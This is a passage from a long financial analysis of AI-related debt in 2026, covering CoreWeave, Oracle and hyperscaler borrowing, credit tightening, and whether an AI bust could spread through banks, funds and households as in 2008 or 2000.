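| Oracle | 385 | 4 December 2026 | $385,000 | 27% |
| Nvidia | 139 | 6 November 2026 | $139,000 | 11% |
| Microsoft | 34 | 4 December 2025 | $34,000 | 3% |

These percentages are probably too high as forecasts. Sellers of swaps want to be paid for taking a risk, and some buyers are hedging other risks. Traders were already using Oracle's swaps as a general bet against AI in November 2025, according to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*. Banks that lend to the builders of Oracle's data centres also buy the swaps, and Morgan Stanley thought this was a key reason for the heavy trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025).

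Users of the betting site Polymarket were less pessimistic about CoreWeave than swap traders were. In late November they put its chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the bet covers a shorter period than the swaps and a company can default without going bankrupt. The change in swap prices is more informative than their level. The senators had quoted about 640 basis points for CoreWeave and 151 for Oracle, and both prices have since more than doubled.

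### CoreWeave

The January letter said that CoreWeave had borrowed more than $14 billion, but the company already owed $21.4 billion by the end of 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). By the end of September 2026 it owed $46.9 billion, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). It also had $18.7 billion of lease liabilities.

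The other figures in this table are from the third-quarter results of CoreWeave (2026).

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365 million | $3,661 million |
| Operating income | $52 million | $207 million |
| Net interest expense | $310 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Debt at end of quarter | $14.0 billion | $46.9 billion |

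CoreWeave's interest was four times its operating income, down from six times a year earlier. Interest took about 23% of revenue in both quarters, so revenue has kept pace with it. But interest rises later than debt, and the company borrowed a net $11.8 billion in the third quarter alone. It expects to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion of interest in the fourth quarter, which would again be about 23% of revenue if revenue grows as it expects.

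Repaying debt is a more urgent problem for CoreWeave than paying interest. Freedom Bunker's figures show that its operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash in the third quarter, while it spent $9.44 billion on property and equipment. It also had $10.6 billion of debt due within a year and only $4.1 billion of unrestricted cash. If it stopped building, that cash and another year of operating cash flow at the same pace would total about $12 billion, just enough to repay that debt. But it would also give up much of its future income.

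CoreWeave's order backlog, which Intrator says more than covers its debts, was $132.5 billion at the end of September. Deutsche Bank estimated in October that about two-thirds of the backlog came from customers with investment-grade ratings, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. That is a strength, but CoreWeave earns the money only if it delivers the computing power, and it must raise much of the cost first. Freedom Bunker cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that CoreWeave needs another $76 billion of financing to fulfil its orders. Goldman Sachs put the need at $22.9 billion if customers prepay 20% of their contracts, and $36.7 billion if they don't.

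Prepayments matter a great deal to CoreWeave, which expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave can still borrow against chips and customer contracts, but a failed project could expose the rest of the company to losses. Protos reports that $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's debt is recourse debt, which lets lenders pursue the borrower's other assets as well as the collateral.

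CoreWeave still depends on a few customers, but less than it did. Microsoft provided about 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to Aktiencheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026). CoreWeave's quarterly filing (2026) shows that its largest customer provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and the second largest 20%, while a year earlier one customer provided 72%. No customer accounted for more than 35% of the backlog in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, down from 85%. Having more customers reduces the risk only if they can pay. Meta has promised $35 billion through 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, but OpenAI is financially much weaker than Microsoft.

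CoreWeave's trouble does not seem to be weak demand. *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the company raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Rents for its older chips rose by 30% to 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News, which helps lenders who hold such chips as collateral. The short seller Jim Chanos objects that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2% to 3% on its invested capital. A company can't prosper for long earning 3% on its capital while paying nearly 10% on its bonds. But much of CoreWeave's capital is in unfinished sites, so its return should rise as they open, and the main question for its lenders is whether it will rise enough.

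Lenders knew from the start that CoreWeave was risky. Moody's rated it Ba3, three notches below investment grade, in May 2025, according to Der Aktionär's *CoreWeave* (2025). CoreWeave's shares fell from a high of $183 in June 2025 to $48.73 on 10 November 2026, then jumped by nearly 20% after the results. Its bonds did not recover in the same way, and by 25 November they yielded more than 17%. Lenders take less reassurance from good revenue figures because they can only get back what they are owed, while shareholders can gain without limit if CoreWeave grows.

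Not all neoclouds have this problem. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Fall Premarket* reports that the research firm Morningstar found Nebius had minimal net debt because it had raised money by selling shares and convertible securities. CoreWeave and the neocloud IREN have borrowed more heavily.

### Oracle

Oracle is a long-established, profitable software company, but it depends heavily on OpenAI. It owed $167 billion, including leases, in its 2026 financial year, according to Aktiencheck's *Oracle Anleihen*. In one recent quarter it generated $23.1 billion of operating cash flow but spent $28.5 billion on capital projects. It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year.

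In July, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of its AI spending and "an uncertain path to profitability", according to iTnews' *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. Another cut would put its bonds below investment grade, or "junk". Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds and would have to sell. Fear of those sales can raise Oracle's borrowing costs well before any downgrade.

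On 4 December Oracle's swap price reached a record 385 basis points, almost twice its 2008 peak of 198. The yield on its 2036 bond rose to 8.91%, and its shares fell 7.8% that day. The cause was news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, not bad results from Oracle, so investors now treat OpenAI's sales as a guide to whether Oracle can pay its debts.

Oracle has tried to offer reassurance about its finances. In late October or early November, it set a limit on new financing until the 2030 financial year. A few days later, on 2 November, it reached that limit by raising $20 billion from shares and bonds, and then declared the OpenAI contract fully funded. Aktiencheck reports that Morgan Stanley doubts the contract is fully funded, pointing to supplier finance and growing lease commitments. Bondholders are suing Oracle, claiming that when it sold $18 billion of notes, it hid its plans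 to borrow more and its dependence on OpenAI. A New York court refused to dismiss the case on 2 December, but did not decide whether Oracle hid anything.

Even so, a downgrade of Oracle's debt is a more realistic danger than a default. A default would take much more than a disappointing year at OpenAI, because Oracle's existing businesses bring in cash and it could cut construction or sell more shares.

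### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The strongest hyperscalers have high credit ratings. The January letter described Microsoft as AAA-rated, the highest possible rating, and in 2025 S&P rated Alphabet AA+ and Meta AA-. iTnews reports that in October 2026 S&P's Mark Habib saw no need to change the hyperscalers' ratings, although he thought it "safe to assume" they had debts S&P could not see.

S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to IT-Online's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). Most of the spending behind this is optional. Alphabet could stop ordering new chips and soon have plenty of cash again, but CoreWeave could not do the same without losing the growth its lenders are counting on.

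Borrowing has become more expensive even for these companies. Aktiencheck puts the premium that Alphabet and Meta pay at two to three percentage points over a benchmark rate, which seems high when Nvidia's swaps cost less than 1.4 points. Part of the rise in everyone's borrowing costs is unrelated to AI, since the US government was paying more than 5% on ten-year debt in early December.

### Investors and lenders in trouble

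The clearest case of forced selling in 2026 involved shares, not loans to AI companies. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, used borrowed money to bet on AI infrastructure. It reported a return of 439% for the first half of the year, and its assets peaked at $45 billion, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

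Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* reported that several of the fund's disclosed holdings, including CoreWeave and Nebius, fell by more than 35% in July. A leveraged fund can't wait for prices to recover. For example, a fund with $10 billion of its own money might borrow another $10 billion and buy $20 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 35%, the fund loses $7 billion and has only $3 billion left to protect its lenders. They then make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and the fund has to sell. On 30 July Situational Awareness sold most of its listed shares, many of them to the investment firm Citadel, according to The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*. It kept its private investments, including a stake in Anthropic.

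Some of the shares rose soon afterwards, so the fund may have been right about AI and still lost heavily because it had borrowed too much. Warren thinks AI companies could fail in the same way. But the banks that had lent to the fund helped arrange an orderly sale, and the fund quickly found a large buyer.

In February 2026 Blue Owl, Meta's partner in the Hyperion data centre, ended regular withdrawals from one of its private credit funds, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, and began returning money to investors as it sold loans. The fund lent mainly to mid-sized businesses, not data centres. Many private credit investors were then worried that AI would ruin the software companies their funds had lent to, which is almost the opposite of the fear that AI will earn too little. The episode is weak evidence of trouble in AI debt, but it shows that people who put savings into private credit cannot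 always withdraw them when they want to.

### How credit tightened in autumn 2026

Lenders had been getting more demanding for months before October. A Nevada data-centre project that Nvidia was expected to lease sold junk bonds at a yield of 5.9% in February and 6.74% in April, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The project and the expected tenant were the same, so the rise probably reflects a change in the market.

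CoreWeave's shares fell about 16% on 14 October, after Bloomberg reported that some of its unsecured debt had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, a common sign of financial strain. Its bond yields reached nearly 15%, and a Wells Fargo strategist said the easy money of the first nine months was ending, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. Some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt, and some companies shelved planned bond offerings, according to iAfrica, which did not name them.

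On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to The Tribune's *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 bn in debt*. He expected most of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge. He gave no lending figures, and he runs SpaceX, which competes with them. He also said that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt for chips, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts 'Guppy-Level Death' for Cloud Rivals* reported that the company's filing showed a binding commitment to a lease that was not yet final and had no agreed price. Ekonomist's *Musk’tan yapay zeka sektörü için "Kıyamet" uyarısı*, based on Reuters reporting, noted that nobody had independently confirmed how far credit had tightened.

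Musk was probably right that companies with little other income faced much worse borrowing terms, but went too far in saying that they could hardly borrow at all. The bond market as a whole certainly stayed open. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion between 29 October and early November, UA.News reports. Those sales do not disprove his claim, because much of the money may have gone to stronger borrowers. CoreWeave's decision to avoid unsecured debt fits his description better.

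Credit scares can also pass. In November 2025, investors withdrew more than 40% of their peak orders for an Amazon bond after seeing the final price, and another company pulled its bond sale, according to The Business Times' *AI bubble and growth fears are creeping into US credit markets* (2025). AI companies then borrowed record sums in 2026. The later scare is more serious, though, because its 17% yields are far higher than any in the earlier one.

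### The loans due in 2027 to 2029

Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, iAfrica reports. Refinancing, which means taking out a new loan to repay an old one, is normal for data centres. Builders often use short construction loans and replace them with longer-term debt once tenants have moved in.

The owner of a data centre full of paying tenants can still fail to refinance its debt. Suppose the data centre earns $100 million a year after running costs and has a $1 billion loan due in 2028. A new lender wants those earnings to be at least 1.25 times the interest, so interest can't exceed $80 million a year. At 7% interest, the owner can borrow up to $1.14 billion, enough to repay the old loan. At 11%, it can borrow only $727 million and must find the other $273 million from its own funds, or default.

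Advait Arun, whose 2025 study of data-centre finance the senators cited in January, had worried most about many loans falling due together. By the summer of 2026 he thought this danger had receded because developers were selling bonds instead, according to PREA Quarterly (2026). But the October sell-off made selling bonds much more expensive for weak borrowers. Those that had already sold long-dated bonds at 7% are safe for some years, while those that planned to do so in 2027 may have missed their chance.

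### Are lenders being careful, or is credit drying up?

Much of the evidence suggests that lenders are pricing risk sensibly. They charge CoreWeave far higher rates than Oracle, and Oracle far higher rates than Nvidia, which roughly reflects each company's ability to repay. Before 2008, by contrast, many lenders barely distinguished between good and bad mortgages. Higher rates should also stop some neoclouds from building data centres that would never have earned enough to repay their loans.

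Caution that is prudent for each lender can be disastrous for a borrower that needs new money to finish a project. A half-built data centre earns no rent, and a neocloud that can't pay for its chips can't deliver the orders that were supposed to repay its earlier loans. Lenders also became cautious only after months of record borrowing, and charging more for new loans does not make the old ones safer.

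Both readings are probably right, but about different borrowers. Alphabet and Microsoft can still borrow, and could manage for a while without new loans, so for them the higher rates are mostly a healthy restraint. Heavily indebted neoclouds are finding credit increasingly hard to get, though CoreWeave may get through if its customers pay the promised $9 billion on time. Oracle is the hardest to classify. It can still raise tens of billions of dollars, but it is one downgrade away from a junk rating, and whether it avoids that depends partly on how much OpenAI can sell.

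## Could losses spread through the financial system as they did in 2008?

If CoreWeave or another neocloud went bankrupt, its lenders would lose money and its shareholders would lose more, but that alone would not be a financial crisis. For an AI bust to resemble 2008, the losses would have to ruin the lenders too, and make people afraid to lend to anyone else. The big American banks probably have enough capital to prevent that, though hedge funds that borrow heavily are a weak point. Falling share prices would probably do more damage than losses on loans, because households would spend less. That could cause a serious recession even if every large bank survived.

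### How mortgage losses became a crisis

American mortgage debt almost doubled from $5.3 trillion in 2001 to $10.5 trillion in 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Only about $1.3 trillion of it was subprime, meaning loans to people with poor credit records. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time, later told the commission that the likely losses on subprime loans were too small to explain the crisis on their own. Investors had lost far more on technology shares a few years earlier, and the banks had survived. The mortgage losses did more harm because of which firms bore them and how those firms had funded themselves.

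Lenders sold most of the subprime loans they made to Wall Street firms, which pooled thousands of loans and sold investors slices of the payments, a process called securitisation. The firms then pooled the riskier slices from many deals and sliced those payments again, and credit rating agencies gave most of the new securities their top rating. A bank in Germany could own securities backed by other securities, which were in turn backed by mortgages in Florida, and have little idea which homeowners it depended on. A lender that planned to sell a loan within weeks had little reason to check whether the borrower could repay it.

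Many firms that held these securities had very little capital, the money a lender gets from its owners and does not have to repay. Capital absorbs losses first. The table compares two lenders that each have $100 billion of loans and lose 4% of that amount. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Lender with 3% capital | Lender with 10% capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loans before the loss | 100 | 100 |
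| Borrowed money | 97 | 90 |
| Capital before the loss | 3 | 10 |
| Loans after the loss | 96 | 96 |
| Capital after the loss | −1 | 6 |

The lender with 3% capital is insolvent, meaning it could not repay everyone even if it sold everything it owned. The other lender survives, but it may still cause trouble. To get back to 10% capital without raising new money, it would have to sell $36 billion of its loans, because its remaining $6 billion of capital can support only $60 billion.

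The investment bank Bear Stearns was in much the same position as the weaker lender. The commission found that at the end of 2007 the bank had $11.8 billion of capital and owed $383.6 billion, so its capital was about 3% of what it owed.

It was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Overnight lenders can decline to renew their loans the next morning. Anyone who suspects a firm is insolvent has a reason to withdraw their money before others do, because the last to ask may get nothing. The result is a run, which can destroy a firm that might otherwise have survived. A firm that loses its funding has to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices. Other firms with the same assets then record losses, and some of them have to sell too. Economists call this a fire sale.

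*A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025) describes how the 2008 crisis spread from Wall Street to Michigan, where Lisa Cook, now a Fed governor, was then teaching. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers defaulted in September 2008, a money market fund could no longer pay its investors the $1 a share they expected. Investors rushed to leave such funds, and the funds stopped buying the short-term debt that car finance companies relied on. Car loans became scarce, sales collapsed, and unemployment in Michigan rose above 14%, with job losses among people who had nothing to do with subprime mortgages.

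### What the crisis cost

National unemployment reached 10% in 2009. The Treasury counted 8.8 million lost jobs, and the commission estimated that about four million families had lost their homes by early 2011. Cook said that in Michigan, foreclosures more than tripled between 2006 and 2010 and home values fell by 33%.

Estimates of lost wealth range from nearly $11 trillion (the commission) to $17 trillion (Ramzanali's paper) and nearly $20 trillion (Warren). Warren's number may come from a 2012 Treasury report, which gave $19.2 trillion in 2011 dollars. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in inflation adjustment and in the dates measured, since share prices had recovered a good deal by the time the commission reported. All three figures also include falls in house prices that would have happened even if no bank had failed, so none measures the cost of the banking panic alone.

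### From private credit to insurers and pensions

Private credit funds would be among the first lenders to lose money in an AI bust. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. The developer puts in $10 million and borrows $90 million from a private credit fund. The fund got $60 million of that from insurers and pension funds and borrowed the other $30 million from a bank. If the developer defaults, the fund can recover only what the data centre sells for.

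| Sale price of the data centre | Developer loses | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $10 million | nothing | nothing |
| $70 million | $10 million | $20 million | nothing |
| $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | nothing |
| $30 million | $10 million | $60 million | nothing |
| $20 million | $10 million | $60 million | $10 million |

If the data centre loses half its value, the fund's investors lose two-thirds of their money and the bank still gets all of its money back. A real fund makes many loans, so one default would hurt it less. But if a fund lends mostly to AI companies, many of them could default together.

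These funds are also less vulnerable to a run than Lehman was. Their investors usually commit money for years, or can take out only a small share each quarter. According to the Chinese business news site Yicai, the Fed's November report found that share prices of business development companies had fallen, more money was leaving than coming in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. Those limits are hard on savers who need their money, but they keep the funds from having to sell loans at whatever price they can get. The danger is that investors who can't withdraw from a private fund will sell something else, such as stocks.

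High-yield bond funds, which also hold some of the riskier data-centre debt, are more vulnerable. Their investors can usually withdraw money on any business day, but the funds may need much longer to sell a risky bond at a decent price. In March 2020, withdrawals from corporate bond funds became so heavy that the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds for the first time.

Life insurers have less capital than private credit funds, but most of their customers can't leave quickly without paying a penalty. If an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital put $5 billion into risky AI debt and lost 40% of it, the $2 billion loss would take a quarter of its capital. If it had put in $20 billion, the same percentage loss would take all of its capital. The risk therefore depends on how much of this debt individual insurers hold, which the published totals do not show.

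The insurer AIG needed an $85 billion loan from the Fed in 2008, largely because it had sold huge amounts of insurance against losses on mortgage securities without setting aside the money to pay. Banks now buy similar protection on some of their AI loans. The sellers usually hand over the money in advance, which makes a repeat of AIG less likely, but some of them may have borrowed that money from other banks. Part of the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) examines how far banks rely on these sellers.

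A traditional pension fund can't suffer a run, because it pays its members over decades. If it loses money on AI debt, employers or taxpayers have to contribute more. Someone with a 401(k) account bears the loss directly. Warren's image of a falling climber roped to insurance and pension funds is a fair description of who would lose money. But the 2008 crash was so destructive because losses at some lenders brought down others, and pension losses do not usually do that.

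In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) described private credit as a growing vulnerability but seemed to suggest it might be less urgent than government debt.

### From funds to banks

Banks have lent heavily to private credit funds, hedge funds and other nonbanks. Adrian (2025) reported in *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* that many American and euro-area banks had exposures to nonbanks larger than their Tier 1 capital, the capital that absorbs losses first. Losses on these exposures would wipe out a bank's Tier 1 capital only if nearly all the borrowers defaulted and repaid almost nothing. If a bank's exposure is 120% of its Tier 1 capital and it loses 5% of the exposure, it loses 6% of that capital.

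The Fed puts the largest banks' exposure to AI finance at nearly $1 trillion. A 10% loss on all of it would cost them about $100 billion, which would be severe because the total includes lending to relatively safe borrowers such as Microsoft and electricity companies. In the Fed's June 2025 stress test, 22 large banks had enough capital to absorb more than $550 billion of losses in a hypothetical recession and stay above the required minimum. The banks should therefore be able to survive an AI bust by itself. But a bust would probably come with a recession, so they would also lose money on credit cards and office loans, and one bank might have lent far more to AI companies than the others.

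Banks can also fail without making bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank lost money on safe government-backed bonds when interest rates rose. Its depositors, many of them technology start-ups, knew one another and panicked together, and in March 2023 they tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. A bank that depends on deposits from AI start-ups could have a similar problem if investors stopped funding those companies. According to Yicai, the Fed found that banks still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, although pressure from deposits was far below its 2022 level and capital was close to a record high.

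Warren also warned that losses could reach local banks. The Fed's exposure figure covers only the largest bank holding companies, so it gives little idea how much a small bank near a big construction site could lose on loans to contractors, hotels and landlords.

### Hedge funds and forced selling

Barr was more worried about hedge funds than about defaults on AI debt. Many hedge funds buy shares with money borrowed from large banks' prime brokerage departments, which also handle their trades. Yicai reports that the Fed found hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it. Hedge funds have also grown to about $13 trillion of assets worldwide, more than three times as much as in 2013, according to IMF research described in Dünya's *IMF'den küresel finans sistemine yeni uyarı*.

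Borrowing turns a modest fall in prices into a lot of selling. Suppose a group of hedge funds has $100 billion of its own money, borrows $300 billion, and buys $400 billion of shares. Its lenders will not let it hold shares worth more than four times its own money.

1. Share prices fall by 5%. The shares are now worth $380 billion, and the funds have $80 billion of their own money left.
2. They can now own only $320 billion of shares, so they sell $60 billion.
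3. The selling pushes prices down by another 3%. The remaining shares are worth about $310 billion, and the funds' own money falls to about $70 billion.
4. They can now own only about $282 billion, so they sell another $29 billion.

A 5% fall has led to almost $90 billion of sales, but the lenders have not yet lost anything. They lose money only if prices drop so fast that the funds run out of capital before they can sell. This happened in March 2021 to Archegos, a family investment firm that had made huge bets on a few shares with borrowed money. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, but the wider financial system was hardly affected.

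Barr thought a sharp reversal in AI could lead to "self-reinforcing fire sales". He also noted that banks' dealings with hedge funds become riskier when share prices swing, although the largest banks' capital is a "bulwark", Asianet Newsable reported. Recent evidence is mildly reassuring. When Situational Awareness had to sell its shares in July, its lenders found a buyer. The IMF observed in October that hedge funds had cut some of their short-term borrowing in government bond markets without causing turmoil, according to The Business Times. But funds may not find buyers if many of them have to sell the same shares at once.

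AI software could make such selling worse. If many traders rely on a few similar models trained on similar data, they may react to the same news in the same way. Richter quotes Barr's warning that a flaw shared by many models could cause failures "with systemic consequences". This risk would exist even if AI companies had borrowed nothing to build data centres.

### Falling shares and household spending

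Shareholders would lose far more than lenders in a large AI bust. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of a year's US output, and investors in other countries another $15 trillion. Ramzanali also gives the $20 trillion figure.

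People who lose wealth spend less. A common rule of thumb is that each dollar of lost stock wealth cuts yearly spending by two to four cents. At three cents, a loss of $20 trillion would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or nearly 2% of the current economy. Gopinath's estimate is similar. She thought growth in household spending would fall by 3.5 percentage points, which would reduce economic growth by about two points before counting any cuts in business investment.

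In *House of Debt* (2014), the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi give a good reason to expect less damage than in 2008, even though the $20 trillion is about the same as Warren's figure for household losses then. American households lost about $5 trillion of financial wealth between 2000 and 2002, mostly on shares, and kept increasing their spending. They lost a similar amount on housing a few years later, and their spending fell by 8% between 2007 and 2009.

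Mian and Sufi's explanation is debt. A family with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage has $20,000 of its own money in the house. If house prices fall by 20%, it loses all of that and owes $20,000 more than the house is worth. A richer family that loses $40,000 on shares it bought with savings is worse off by the same amount but owes nothing. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares held by households, and most of them can absorb a loss without cutting back on groceries.

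Yicai reports that household debt has also kept falling as a share of GDP and is below its historical median, and that most homeowners have a lot of equity in their houses. Late payments on car loans are well above their usual level, so some poorer households are already struggling. These households own few shares, though, and an AI bust would hurt them mainly through job losses.

### Cancelled data centres

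Construction is part of GDP, so halting it reduces output even if nobody defaults. Moody's expects hyperscalers to spend $785 billion in 2026, and halving that would cut spending by roughly $390 billion. Much of the money buys chips and other equipment from abroad, especially Taiwan. If imports made up half of the lost spending, American output would fall by about $195 billion, or around 0.6%, and most of the remaining loss would fall on Asian manufacturers.

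The housing bust was much bigger in this respect. Home building fell from more than 6% of US output in 2006 to about 2.5% by 2010, and it employed far more people per dollar than data centres do.

An AI bust could leave some towns with expensive equipment that nobody needs. Richter quotes Barr as saying that substations and power lines will be useful in some areas whatever happens to AI, but may sit idle for years in others. After the telecoms boom, some regions were left with unused cables, known as "dark fibre". If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to help pay for the power station.

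Adding the rough estimates for spending and construction gives a loss of around 2.5% of output. That would be a worse recession than in 2001, when output barely fell, but a milder one than in 2008 and 2009, when it fell by about 4%. The estimate leaves out any tightening of credit, which is the part of Warren's warning that would make this a financial crisis. It also leaves out any help from lower interest rates. According to AP, many Fed officials blame data-centre construction for rising prices of chips, electricity and copper, so a bust would ease inflation and make it easier for the Fed to cut rates.

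### What officials expect

Officials at the Fed and the IMF take the danger of an AI bust seriously but have not predicted a repeat of 2008. The most widely quoted evidence is the Fed's survey of financial professionals in September and October 2026, in which 20 of only 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a leading risk. They included contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, Lichtenberg reports. In the previous survey, 10 of 20 respondents had named AI.

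| Survey | Share naming AI as a leading risk |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 9% |
| Autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Spring 2026 | 50% |
| Autumn 2026 | 87% |

The two figures for 2025 are from Federal Reserve data. The rise is too large to dismiss, even in such a small sample, but it is easy to misread. The question in the spring survey was about the shocks that would do the most harm "if realized" in the next 12 to 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026), so someone could name AI while thinking a bust quite unlikely. "AI" also included cyberattacks that use AI, as Schroeder points out, so the 87% did not all have debt in mind. The respondents thought cyberattacks and government debt could have the most severe consequences, according to Yicai.

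The IMF said in October that an AI correction, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks "do not necessarily threaten financial stability" by themselves. They could become systemic if other weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing by investors, amplified them. But Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF told reporters that "an AI market correction will affect the real economy", according to The Business Times.

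Two of these risks could easily occur together, because higher bond yields could reduce the value of AI shares, as Vamvakidis and Wu warn. Investors expect most of AI's profits to come years from now, and a higher interest rate makes distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 now at an interest rate of 5%, but only $56 at 6%. The one-point rise cuts that profit's present value by about 9%, even without any bad news about AI.

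The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets. Banks as a whole had enough capital, but those with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with "weak" capital, compared with 18% in the 2025 test. Dünya explains that this does not mean those banks would fail. The rise also does not necessarily mean that banks have become weaker, because the 2025 test used a different scenario, according to Adrian, in which the economy stagnated while prices rose.

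The Fed has begun modelling its own AI scenarios. In November its chairman, Kevin Warsh, described one in which companies earn less than expected from AI, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises, AP reports. This scenario is much closer to the dot-com bust than to 2008, since Warsh did not mention failing banks. He stressed that the scenarios are illustrative, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*, so they show what the Fed thinks is worth preparing for rather than what it expects to happen.

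Barr's judgement deserves the most weight because he addressed Warren's question most directly. On 16 November he said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because AI companies' debt was still limited. He also said that there might be no bust, and that there could be enough demand to fully use every data centre under construction.

His reasoning about direct losses has a weakness, because subprime debt was limited too, and the small size of the losses did not prevent the 2008 crisis. Subprime debt totaled $1.3 trillion, about 9% of a year's output. Public AI debt is $1.1 trillion, which is less than 4% of output because the economy is now more than twice as big. The better reasons for reassurance are that very rich companies owe much of the AI debt and that most of its known holders have not bought it with overnight loans. Both could change if the hyperscalers' credit weakens or if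 more lenders start funding AI loans with short-term money.

### What happened in 42 countries

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) examines 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When debt and asset prices had both grown very quickly over three years, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

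The result sounds like strong support for Warren, since AI companies have plainly had rapid growth in both debt and share prices. But the study's conditions apply to one of two whole sectors of a country's economy:

- For businesses, growth in debt relative to GDP must be in the top fifth of all the cases in the study, and growth in share prices in the top third.
- For households, growth in debt relative to GDP must be in the top fifth, and growth in house prices in the top third.

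The United States does not seem to meet either set of conditions. Share prices have probably risen fast enough, but the Fed found that total business debt was still slowly falling relative to GDP, according to Yicai. Business debt remains high by historical standards, but the study's test is based on how fast debt grows. Household debt is also falling relative to GDP, and house prices are rising only slowly.

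AI companies are too small a part of the business sector to change the result on their own. US output is a little over $30 trillion a year. Even if all $1.1 trillion of public AI debt had been issued in the past three years, and other companies' debt had grown in line with the economy, business debt would have risen by less than four percentage points of GDP. Other companies' debt has evidently grown more slowly than the economy.

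Business debt leaves out the $3 trillion of leases and other commitments. The study did not count such commitments in earlier booms either, so adding them now would invalidate the comparison with its 40% figure. The 7% figure doesn't apply either, because it describes periods when neither debt nor asset prices were growing unusually fast. The risk is probably between the two, and closer to 7% as long as the rest of American business keeps its borrowing down.

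Even a 40% chance would have meant that most such booms did not end in a crisis within three years. The study's main point was that crises are predictable enough for governments to act early. Warren could reasonably use that argument even though the study's warning sign is not present.

### Would it be more like 2000?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission under Joe Biden, expects an AI bust to do damage closer to the dot-com crash's than to that of 2008. He does not usually play down the risks of AI. In 2023 he said that a financial crisis caused by traders relying on the same AI models was "nearly unavoidable" without new rules.

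The dot-com crash is relevant to Warren's argument because telecoms companies had borrowed heavily. WorldCom, a large American telephone company, went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt. Banks, insurers and pension funds lost money on telecoms loans and bonds. Yet only four American banks failed in 2001 and 11 in 2002, compared with 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. Based on the dates in the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, the 2001 recession lasted eight months and the one that began in 2007 lasted 18.

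In 2001, the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year, and house prices kept rising while shares fell. Both helped, but they might not next time. AP reports that in November 2026 inflation was rising and many Fed officials wanted to raise rates. Government bond yields were also high, which would make it more expensive for the government to borrow to fight a recession.

On the other hand, today's largest technology companies are much more profitable than most dot-com firms were. Jefferson (2025), a speech by the Fed's vice chair, cited the real and growing earnings of established AI companies as one difference between the AI boom and the late 1990s. This is less true of OpenAI and the neoclouds, and the speech came before the record borrowing of 2026.

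Gensler is probably right about the kind of damage, but there could be considerably more of it than in 2001 because Americans have so much more money in shares. The comparison with 2008 fits some parts of the financial system better than others.

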